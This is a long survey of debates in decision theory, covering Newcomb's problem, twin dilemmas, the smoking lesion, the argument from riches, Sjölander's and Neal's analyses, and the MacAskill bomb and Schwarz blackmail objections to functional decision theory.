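In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that an agent can control events she has no causal contact with, including past ones. His main example is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, which gives the same payoffs as the twin dilemma.

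Each system also has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, with no delay and no signal between them. They could not make the two boards differ even if someone offered them ten million dollars to do it. He concludes that each in effect controls what the other writes. An agent's copy cannot cooperate while the agent defects, and he thinks that defecting because one imagines this outcome is "totally crazy".

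To bring in the past, he supposes that the authorities made the copy on Monday and that the systems choose on Friday. The system's state on Monday and its program already determine what it will do. If someone stored that state untouched and ran it after Friday's choice, it would make the same choice. So in choosing on Friday, the system settles what Monday's state was always going to produce. He distinguishes this from changing the past, which would require something about Monday to be one way and then become another, as when someone replaces the milk in a fridge with juice.

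His argument relies on compatibilism, the view that an agent can choose freely even if earlier events determine her choice. According to a traditional argument against free will, if the past and the laws of nature permit only one act, then being free to do otherwise would require being free to choose the past or the laws, which nobody is. He agrees that freedom would require this, but concludes that since the agent is free, she does in some sense choose the past. He adds that in a deterministic world the future is already fixed too, so control over the past is not much more puzzling than control over the future.

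This comparison weakens one argument for two-boxing, that the contents of the box are already fixed. The past and future are equally fixed, but they still differ in the way that matters to CDT, which is whether an intervention on the act would change them. If an experimenter changed the system's act on Friday, later events would change but Monday's state would not.

He also suggests rehearsing Newcomb's problem with toy money. A player who tries every trick she can think of will find the opaque box full whenever she takes only that box, and will come to feel that she decides what it contains. Rehearsing the smoking lesion has a stranger result. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that someone imagines starting life over and over, refusing to smoke each time. If the correlation between smoking and the lesion held, she would almost never have the lesion, whatever the rate in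 the population. Either her choice controls the lesion, or the correlation would not hold in her repeated trials. He leans towards the second answer, and expects the correlation to fail in some versions of Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma too.

One commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objects that this argument faces the problem of counterpossibles. If both systems are programs that defect on these inputs, they cannot both cooperate, just as they cannot differ. So the reason for ruling out the mismatched outcomes also rules out one of the matched ones. The agent can reply, as Yudkowsky does for FDT, that she knows both mismatched outcomes are impossible but does not yet know which matched one is. This is a claim about what she knows, and an evidential theorist can make it without mentioning control. Another commenter objects that "control" is a misleading word for a correlation.

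A commenter on the same copy points out that a CDT agent who changed herself to get the same benefits would take one box only with predictors who made their forecasts after the change. If the forecast came earlier, she would still take two boxes, even if the predictor had foreseen the change. The twin argument has no such limit, because the systems' choices match whether or not either made a commitment before the copying.

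An agent can also one-box by reasoning only about physical causes. If the predictor simulates her, she may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation or the real agent. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, is 99% confident that both versions will take one box, and cares only about what the real agent wins.

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She is the simulation | $1,000,010 | $10 |
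| She is the real agent | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Average | $995,005 | $495,505 |

In the top row her act physically causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT recommends taking one box. Carlsmith does not think this rescues CDT. A simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing by filling someone else's box, so CDT again recommends taking both. For the same reason, the method does not help in the twins case, where each twin wants money only for themselves. A predictor might also work without a simulation, for example by studying people similar to the agent.

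### Whether FDT is causal decision theory on a better graph

Defenders of FDT can accept the same recommendations without saying that anyone controls the past. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT that evaluates rules and uses a logical notion of causality. On this view, the CDT agent who defects against her copy has left arrows out of her causal graph.

In *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, Soares argues that the whiteboard example seems magical because of the word "you". If two identical copies exist, he thinks there is no further fact about which one is you, so the word refers to both. Complete copies of a person are rare, but he thinks that a small part of her, her decision algorithm, can exist in many places. A predictor who could never guess what she will draw on a whiteboard may easily work out how many boxes she will take. He therefore denies that he himself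 controls the past. In his view, his algorithm controls what comes after each of its instances, some of which may come before him, but nothing that came before the earliest instance.

He compares this with two people using calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and places a bet on the answer. Later, the other tests whether 1331 is prime and checks 7 along the way. Both calculations include the same piece of arithmetic, but it would be odd to say that the longer one caused the bet.

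Vladimir Nesov's comment on Carlsmith's essay gives another reason to attribute control to the algorithm rather than to any one copy of the agent. Each of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, may hold a copy, and every copy writes the same whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if that number is within 1 of the room's number. If the copies write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, and if they write 7, all the rooms are empty. No copy can be said to control the rest, because the number they write determines which of them exist.

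Soares also describes two people playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone. They recognise the game, do the same short calculation, and act alike. He says that the calculation controls both players and that neither player controls the other. Carlsmith replied that he could still imagine feeling in control of the other player, but suspected that he and Soares would soon be arguing about how best to word it.

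Part of the disagreement is substantive. Asked whether he controls his algorithm's output, Soares replied that "the algorithm controls the output of me". On this account, the algorithm is what follows advice about what to choose. Its influence runs forward in time from each instance through ordinary physical causes. But the link between the algorithm and its instances is not a physical cause, and FDT depends on that link whenever the reason for a choice lies beyond the individual agent.

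FDT uses the same formula as CDT, but with a different graph. The new graph is better only if its extra arrows are right, and nobody yet knows how to test them by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem" for FDT.

The two ways of extending CDT also lead to different beliefs in Parfit's hitchhiker, though both recommend paying. An updateless causal theorist standing at the cash machine can say that if she had always been someone who refuses, the driver would have left her in the desert, which is an ordinary causal claim about her past. Soares says that if she refuses now, and the driver predicts accurately, she should picture herself dying in the desert, even though she remembers arriving in the city. He accepts that one could fairly object that this is false.

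## How the payoff of a decision theory should be measured

The theories that recommend taking one box use different graphs, but their defenders share the objection to CDT that one-boxers end up richer. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer with $1,000,000 might ask a two-boxer who claims to be rational. Whether it succeeds depends on which people, or which possible situations, we compare.

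### The argument from riches

The argument has four premises:

1. On average, people who take one box leave with more money than people who take both. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000.
2. The agent knows this before she chooses and has no reason to think that she is an exception.
3. She cares only about how much money she gets.
4. An agent should take the option whose takers she expects, on average, to get more of what she wants.

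So she should take one box.

Causal theorists accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. David Lewis replied in 1981 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit James Joyce with the same defence. One-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one, so the two groups had different sums available to them. Two-boxers take all the money available to them, including the $1,000 that one-boxers leave behind.

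The fourth premise also implies that nobody should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since people who refrain are better off on average by the same margin. Many one-boxers don't want that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, think that an agent should smoke and take one box, so they cannot use the premise as it stands. They measure a theory by the utility its followers would get on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly, and they say that CDT beats EDT by this measure in the smoking case. They must be comparing what the same people, with the same lesions, would get from different policies, because the smokers one would meet die more often than the non-smokers.

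### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a dilemma can reward a bad theory. Suppose a reliable predictor pays only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Alphabetical decision theory would do well there, but nobody would adopt it for that reason. It gives bad advice almost everywhere else, which is independent evidence against it. Someone who dismisses one-boxing because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

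Yudkowsky and Soares also propose a test of fairness. A problem is unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, and fair if it responds only to predictions of what they will do. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because an evidential theorist, a follower of FDT and someone who just dislikes transparent boxes would all find $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that they would take one box.

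This answers the complaint that the problem is rigged against a school of thought, but not the complaint that the two groups chose from different boxes. The predictor pays according to a forecast it made before the agent acted, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether she should treat that forecast as depending on her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent need only "predictably take one box" to get the money, but whatever made her predictable was already true of her when the predictor studied her. A two-boxer can agree that the problem is fair, wish she had been a predictable one-boxer, and still take both boxes.

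### The reply that one-boxers could have done better

Two-boxers counter that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into box B from behind. Whatever the friend sees, he would want the agent to take both.

Arif Ahmed devised a problem called Newcomb insurance to show that this taunt also applies to followers of CDT. Neal (2026) examines it in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The opaque box now holds $100 if the forecast was that the agent would take one box, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, and before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

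| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80% of the time, CDT and EDT both recommend betting on "right" once the agent has chosen. But whatever the forecast was, the first row pays $50 less than the fourth, and the third pays $50 less than the second. Followers of both theories could therefore have done better, and Ahmed concludes that the taunt gives no reason to prefer CDT.

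Neal replies that no ordinary predictor could manage this. Someone who uses CDT to choose a whole plan will want both boxes while she expects a forecast that she will take one, and will change her mind once she leans towards taking both. Her final choice would depend on accidents of timing, which a predictor could foresee only by simulating her thoughts in detail. Neal leaves open whether the same is true of other problems that exploit an agent's changes of mind, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale of two boxes.

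### Imposing a theory on everyone

Both taunts compare acts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that comparing theories requires a measure that refers to theories and is the same for all of them. He complains that philosophers often say a theory gets a case right without saying what doing well would mean.

His framework uses structural equations. Each variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and an "error term", which stands for everything else that affects it. For the smoking lesion, where he allows that smoking might also cause cancer, the equations are

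- Lesion := f₁(ε₁)
- Smoking := f₂(Lesion, ε₂)
- Cancer := f₃(Lesion, Smoking, ε₃)
- Utility := f₄(Smoking, Cancer, ε₄).

Causation runs from right to left in each equation. The error terms are statistically independent, so any common cause of two variables must be included as a separate variable. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, written ε, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. Intervening on smoking means replacing its equation with a fixed value. U(a, ε) is the utility that agent ε would get if an intervention set her act to a, and U(a) is that utility for an agent drawn at random.

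Sjölander then adds one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her own model of the world. Each theory tells her to maximise a different quantity, as her model estimates it:

- EDT: E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who do a
- CDT: E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a
- Personal decision theory (PDT), his own proposal: E(U(a, ε) | ε), the utility that she in particular would get from a.

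He scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if someone made the whole population follow d. He has in mind a policy-maker who could promote a way of deciding through education or regulation.

His results assume that agents' models are correct about the quantity their own theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory under which everyone acts alike, including EDT, and PDT does at least as well as any theory at all. For example, suppose 60% of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40% only if they did not. Under CDT everyone smokes and 60% are happy, while under PDT each person does what suits her and everyone is happy. In the standard version, where smoking is harmless and everyone enjoys it, everyone smokes under both theories. Each person is then $1,000 better off than under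 a version of EDT under which she refrains, because the policy does not change who has the lesion.

The result for PDT is weaker than it sounds. An agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what each act would bring her, so she cannot do worse than someone who goes by averages. Most causal theorists would also reject the result's definition of CDT. In Lewis's formula, an agent uses her own probabilities about her own situation, so if she knows that cigarettes make her ill, the fact that most people enjoy smoking need not lead her to smoke. Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT in this personal way. On that reading, PDT gives the same recommendations as CDT does for an agent who knows everything relevant about herself.

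The assumption about correct models is also awkward for EDT. If everyone follows EDT and acts alike, nobody takes the other option, so there is no average for a model of that option to match. Sjölander acknowledges that this seems circular and replies that the model exists before the act and helps to cause it. But the figures for the option nobody takes would still have to come from the population before the policy, when people chose differently.

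### Newcomb's problem under a policy

For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander's graph includes two paths from an agent's theory to her payoff:

- Theory → Act → Payoff
- Theory → Prediction → Payoff

Background factors such as age, sex and education can affect an agent's theory, her act and the prediction. The arrow from theory to prediction allows for a predictor who picks up signs of how she thinks, such as her eye movements or neural activity. With this arrow, her theory can affect utility other than through her acts. The theorem about PDT assumes that it can't, so the theorem no longer applies.

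CDT and PDT take both boxes, and EDT takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. (One sentence of the paper names CDT and EDT as the two-boxers, but the equation below it correctly has CDT and PDT.) Sjölander assumes that theories with the same recommendation get the same forecasts. With the usual sums of money, a theory's score is then

E(U(d)) = $1,000 × P(both boxes under d) + $1,000,000 × P(forecast of one box under d).

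Let Δ be how much imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast. CDT scores higher if Δ is below $1,000 / $1,000,000, or one in a thousand. If the forecast always matches the imposed theory, Δ is 1 and EDT scores $999,000 higher. If the forecast doesn't depend on the imposed theory, Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

Δ can differ greatly from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor who relies on age and education might be right about most people today, yet miss that a new school curriculum had turned them all into one-boxers. The argument from riches relies on the predictor's record, which doesn't show how the forecasts would respond to such a change.

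Sjölander also considers theories that recommend choosing at random. Suppose a theory has people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then forecasts two boxes with probability p². The score is $1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − p²), which is highest at p = 0.0005. The best theory in this example has people take both boxes once in 2,000 times, and it scores 25 cents more than a theory that always has them take one.

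A causal theorist can accept all these results, because the measure evaluates a theory by what imposing it would cause. As a policy-maker, she would promote one-boxing whenever Δ was above one in a thousand, just as she would sign a binding contract before the forecast. She would still take both boxes once she faced them.

Changing everyone's decision theory also differs from changing one person's. Sjölander leaves interactions between agents for later work, but imposing the same policy on both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would favour cooperation, even if nothing connected their choices. Neal instead compares individuals paired at random from a single population. If 80% of them cooperate, cooperators average $800,000 and defectors $801,000; if 20% do, the averages are $200,000 and $201,000. Defectors do better within each population, but the more cooperative population is far richer.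 The comparison within a population is relevant to what one player should do, while the comparison between populations is relevant to what a government should teach.

### A predictor who could exist

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem may be unreliable because nobody explains how the predictor works. Neal therefore describes a predictor who needs no future technology. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, whether they have studied philosophy, height and brain volume. To learn how people in each category choose, the predictor falsely tells a sample of people that they face someone with a proven record, and watches what they do. If the data do not support the claimed accuracy, the predictor tries again with a new sample and claims a lower accuracy.

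In one of Neal's examples, people fall into two groups. Predicting the majority choice in each group would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor randomly predicts one box for some people in the larger group, and is then right for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. The average winnings can be calculated from Neal's figures.

| | Share of population | Share who take one box | Chance of a one-box forecast | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
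|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31.1% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are more than three times as rich as two-boxers overall, but within each group two-boxers have $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall because most of them belong to the smaller group, whose boxes are always full. A two-boxer who switched to one-boxing would stay in the same group and lose $1,000.

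The theories conflict only if the agent doesn't know too much. In a story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. Neal points out that if she knows how philosophy students usually choose, she can work out that the box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence. So there must be something Neal's participants don't know, such as their own brain volume or which categories favour one box. He proves that if nothing an agent knows distinguishes her category from the others, she should expect the forecast about her to be as reliable as forecasts in general. Real people know a great deal about themselves, and Neal claims only that one can easily imagine a case where they meet this condition.

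An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed. Shafir and Tversky found afterward that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the time, though Neal thinks this is probably too high because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

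### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal expects nearly everyone to agree with CDT about the ordinary smoking lesion. He tries to extend this agreement to Newcomb's problem through two intermediate cases, and asks one-boxers to say where they would disagree with him.

| Case | EDT | CDT and Neal | Who does better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desire | Smoke, by the tickle defence | Smoke | Non-smokers |
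| Lesion affects decision rule | Refrain | Smoke | Non-smokers |
| One forecast for everyone | One box | Both boxes | Two-boxers |
| Forecasts by category | One box | Both boxes | One-boxers |

In the first case, a non-smoker might ask a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so smart. The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and that the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing. But the tickle defence, which relies on the smoker's craving, lets EDT give the same answer as CDT.

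Neal removes the craving in the second case, where everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. An agent now learns nothing about her lesion until she decides, so EDT seems to tell her to refrain. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than others. That person would hardly try to avoid cancer by doing something she considered irrational.

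Two evidential theorists, Ahmed and Ellery Eells, had already ruled this case out. Ahmed called it absurd because a real lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and those people's decision rule could not explain their smoking. Neal stipulates in reply that everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so many of them must be making mistakes.

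Neal also considers a case where the agent can buy a cheap test for the lesion. EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. Ahmed answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because her act is evidence only before she gets it. This makes EDT consistent, but the agent still pays for a result that she knows will not affect EDT's final recommendation.

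In the third case, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody and fills every box if most people would take only one. The agent knows that either 80% or 20% of people are one-boxers and thinks the two equally likely. If she considers herself typical, taking one box raises her probability that most people do so to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But if anyone finds $1,000,000, everyone does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The argument from riches now favours taking both boxes. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each treats her own choice as evidence of what the majority chooses.

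The fourth case is the predictor who uses categories, and here one-boxers are richer again. Neal explains this by a complicated set of common causes shared by the agent's choice and the forecast. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet, any of which might influence how they choose. He thinks an agent who knew exactly which of these links was at work would see that she should take both boxes, just as she would smoke in the lesion case. Since this is true of every possible link, she should also take both when she doesn't know which is real. He suspects that uncertainty about the causes leads people into what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

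A committed evidential theorist will reject the second case and can stop there. The sequence is a bigger problem for people who would smoke in both lesion cases but take one box from this predictor, because they must find a difference between a lesion that affects reasoning and a category that correlates with it.

### Neal's challenge to functional decision theory

FDT seems to offer such a difference, since a predictor may model the agent's decision function and a lesion does not. Neal expects FDT to recommend smoking in both lesion cases. But his predictor doesn't model the agent either and relies only on statistics about other people. If FDT recommends taking both boxes, its followers end up in the poorer group, and the argument from riches counts against FDT too. If it recommends taking one box, the agent must suppose that past participants would have acted differently if her own decision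 function had a different output, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

Neal also thinks FDT is unnecessary even in the cases that suit it best. In his view, a predictor could predict people almost perfectly only by simulating their thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent might be the simulation, and CDT then recommends taking one box unless, as Carlsmith objected, she cares only about herself. Neal doubts that this selfishness is coherent, because people also change from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about her own future self. He sets aside AI systems on digital computers, which a predictor could copy exactly.

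A defender of FDT could accept the first half of the challenge and take both boxes from the category predictor. This follows from FDT's treatment of the smoking lesion case, where it recommends smoking even though non-smokers also do better on average. But average winnings would then no longer be neutral evidence against CDT. Defenders would first have to show that the forecast depends on the agent's function in a way that matters, and causal theorists deny that any non-causal dependence matters.

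The other horn of the dilemma may be less extravagant than Neal suggests. With the usual payoffs, FDT recommends taking one box if the output of the agent's decision function changes the probability that the opaque box is full by more than one in a thousand. If even a few people in the predictor's sample reasoned exactly as the agent does, their choices depended on the same function, so its output might shift the sample's statistics by that much. But FDT has no settled way to determine which strangers run the same function as the agent.

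Defenders can also deny that every accurate predictor is either a statistician or a simulator. If an agent strictly follows a published theory, a predictor can work out her choice on paper without creating a conscious copy of her. Neal could reply that an agent who knows this can also work out what is in the box, so EDT and CDT would both have her take the $1,000. FDT would still recommend taking only one box, because the predictor's calculation would have come out differently if the theory had recommended something else.

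Exact twins raise a similar difficulty for Neal. Neither twin is a simulation, so neither doubts who she is. Neal defends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an example of two embezzlers, arguing that one embezzler's choice is no better evidence about the other's choice than about the choice of any third embezzler of the same type. This is not true of exact twins, whose choices match each other's and nobody else's.

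## Whether these theories are consequentialist

Followers of CDT and FDT disagree about who does better on average, but both claim to choose by results. Yudkowsky and Soares have an FDT agent ask which output of her decision procedure "causes the best outcome". Philosophers call a theory consequentialist if it judges choices by their consequences, which can mean at least three things:

- An agent should rank her options only by the value of their outcomes.
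- She should rank an act by what that act causes.
- She should count only future states.

### Applying the three demands

CDT, EDT, Spohn's theory, updateless CDT and FDT all meet the first demand, because they rank options by averaging the utilities of outcomes. A theory that forbade lying whatever the result would fail it. But the demand excludes little, because an outcome can include almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if an agent dislikes risk, each possible outcome of a risky act has to include the risk she took. Someone who hates lying could likewise count having lied as part of the outcome.

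CDT meets the second demand if "what an act causes" means the difference the act makes. The other three theories do not meet it. Spohn's agent ranks an act by what the decision behind it causes, and an updateless causal theorist ranks it by what her rule causes, so they are consequentialists about decisions and rules respectively, but not about acts. An FDT agent ranks an act by everything that depends on her function's output, including the choice of a twin who has no physical connection to her.

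Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out another oddity. FDT recommends refusing a blackmailer because agents who would refuse rarely receive a demand. The value it assigns to refusing therefore depends mainly on situations in which the agent has nothing to refuse.

The third demand could concern what has value or what can vary with the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent values only the money she will take home, which lies in the future whichever theory she follows. The theories differ over whether an earlier event, the filling of the box, can vary with her choice. CDT's formula does not mention time, but the agent normally believes that her act cannot affect the past. In Spohn's theory, anything after the decision can vary, even if it comes before the act. In updateless CDT, anything after the agent acquired her rule can vary. FDT sets no such starting point,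 because a function's output has no date.

FDT can also give weight to past events for their own sake. Suppose a copy of the agent faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and has already spent the winnings, and the agent cares how well the copy did. The copy's winnings are a further reason to take one box today under FDT, but under updateless CDT they are a reason only if the agent's rule physically influenced the copy.

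| | Ranks options by the value of outcomes | Ranks an act by what it causes | Counts only future states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she believes in backward causation |
| Spohn's theory | Yes | No, by what the decision causes | Only those after the decision |
| Updateless CDT | Yes | No, by what the rule causes | Only those after she acquired the rule |
| FDT | Yes | No, by what depends on the output | No |

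### Joyce's representation theorem

The theories' agreement on the first demand has a mathematical basis. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, then her preferences match expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. In 1999, James Joyce proved a very general version that starts from an agent's preferences and her judgements of likelihood under various suppositions. If both satisfy his axioms, she ranks her options by expected utility, with each outcome's probability taken on the supposition that she performs the act.

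The theorem does not specify which kind of supposition to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it yields evidential or causal decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Joyce's conclusion that decision theories differ in "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and do not offer competing accounts of value.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, all the theories can use the same utilities for the four possible payoffs.

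| | What the agent supposes | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | That she learns of her act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT | An intervention on her act | p | p |
| Spohn's theory | An intervention on her decision | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Updateless CDT | An intervention on her rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| FDT | An intervention on her function's output | 0.99 | 0.01 |

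So a one-boxer need not value money differently from a two-boxer, or care less about consequences. But the theorem cannot settle which supposition is right, and it may show less about their aims than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man whose evidence leads him to think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, but who is so confused about betting that he bets as if the chance were 60%. If probabilities and utilities are just whatever numbers fit an agent's preferences, maximising expected utility is only a way of being consistent.

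Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's theorem covers FDT too. Schwarz doubts this for two reasons. The theorem requires probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition, but an FDT agent may suppose something mathematically false. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic, the facts she is certain of together rule out what she is supposing. The theorem also requires an act to be certain on the supposition that the agent performs it. In the blackmail case, on the supposition that her function returns "refuse", she probably receives no demand and so refuses nothing.

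A defender can answer the second objection by treating the output, instead of the act, as the option, since the output is certain once she supposes it. The first objection is harder, because FDT's graph gives coherent probabilities only if it leaves out the arithmetic that contradicts the supposition. Spohn's theory and updateless CDT avoid this problem because an agent could have made a different decision or had a different rule.

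### The bomb

A theory can rank options by their outcomes and still tell an agent to choose the option with the worst outcome. William MacAskill describes such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took the right box and that the bomb is in the left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

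CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for the right box. FDT does not treat the bomb's presence as fixed when the agent compares her options. Suppose the simulation also included a bomb, so the prediction depends on what she does when she sees one. Let D be the dollar cost of her death, and suppose she takes the left box whenever it is empty.

| On seeing a bomb | Chance of a bomb | Expected cost before she looks | Cost once she sees the bomb |
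|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | 10⁻²⁴ | D × 10⁻²⁴ | D |
| Take the right box | Almost 1 | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

FDT recommends the left box if D × 10⁻²⁴ is less than $100, that is, if D is less than about $10²⁶. MacAskill puts no price on death, so his claim that FDT recommends the left box assumes that the agent values her life at less than that amount. If she values it at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker case, taking the left box costs her 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average. At that valuation, FDT would recommend the left box whenever the predictor's error rate was below about one in 10,000.

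A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, its choice showed only what the real agent does when there is no bomb. Her choice on seeing a bomb then has no influence on the prediction, so FDT recommends the right box. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor make separate forecasts of what she would do with and without a bomb in the left box.

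FDT's recommendation to take the left box also requires the agent to trust the predictor almost completely. Suppose she initially thought there was a probability w that the predictor had tossed a coin to decide where to put the bomb. If her life is worth $1,000,000, the rule of taking the left box even when it contains a bomb has an expected cost of about w × $500,000, while the rule of paying to avoid the bomb costs about $100. FDT therefore recommends the right box if w is above roughly one in 5,000. A real person would surely have at least that much doubt, but MacAskill can stipulate that this agent has none.

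### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, since an agent with no uncertainty does not need expected utility. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would cover cases close to certainty.

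CDT and EDT satisfy the principle because they condition on what the agent sees. Updateless theories break it, whether or not they use logical dependence. Updateless CDT also recommends the left box if the agent's rule physically influenced the simulation, as it would if the predictor studied her before dying. The updateful version of FDT uses logical dependence but takes the bomb as given, so it recommends the right box. The bomb case is therefore an objection to ignoring observations rather than to acausal reasoning itself.

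The principle also implies that the hitchhiker who has reached the city should keep her $1,000, since she too knows exactly what each option will bring. Many people think this is wrong. But someone who pays the driver has at least received the ride, and someone who leaves $1,000 in the transparent box has $1,000,000 in front of her. The agent who takes the bomb gets nothing in return, because all the benefits of her rule come in situations that she can see she is not in.

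### Judging the rule before the observation

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replies to MacAskill that one should judge a rule by its expected value before the observation. MacAskill starts the story after the agent has seen the bomb, but the predictor's error rate implies that other things could have happened. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some process that puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. If 10²⁴ agents whose rule is to take the left box went through it, on average one would burn and the rest would pay nothing. Nearly all agents whose rule is to avoid the bomb would pay $100.

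MacAskill objects that this standard ignores what people learn. He imagines someone who initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. By her initial probabilities, he argues, avocado is the better choice. Demski answers that she could follow the rule of eating whichever she turns out to prefer. By her initial probabilities, this rule is better than always choosing avocado, so an updateless agent eats hummus. Such an agent behaves differently from an ordinary one only when something else, such as a prediction, depends on how she would respond.

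Demski's answer deals with the sandwich case but not the bomb case. MacAskill can agree that taking the left box is the best rule by the agent's earlier probabilities, and still deny that this makes it rational for her to take the box after she has seen the bomb in it.

### Schwarz's objections and the replies

Schwarz makes the same complaint with a more familiar case. Someone has a secret that would ruin her if it came out, and a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would keep it quiet. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and the victim will never face a similar demand again. Under FDT, she should refuse. Schwarz considers this insane, because the demand has already arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

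A commenter replies that such situations hardly ever arise for followers of FDT. A blackmailer who predicted perfectly would never send a demand to someone who was going to refuse. One who sometimes erred would, but rarely enough that FDT would still do better overall. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. But he thinks it is somewhat better to test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. He says CDT generally does better by that test, though he cannot prove that it is the right one.

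The commenter is right about the frequencies, but those frequencies do not settle what a person who has received the demand should do. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. This explains why followers of FDT rarely see a bomb. An agent who does see one can accept the explanation and conclude that the predictor has made one of its rare errors.

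A reader on Schwarz's page quotes another reply, which says that the agent cannot assume her situation is real, because she may be only a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering. If she is going to refuse, she is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real.

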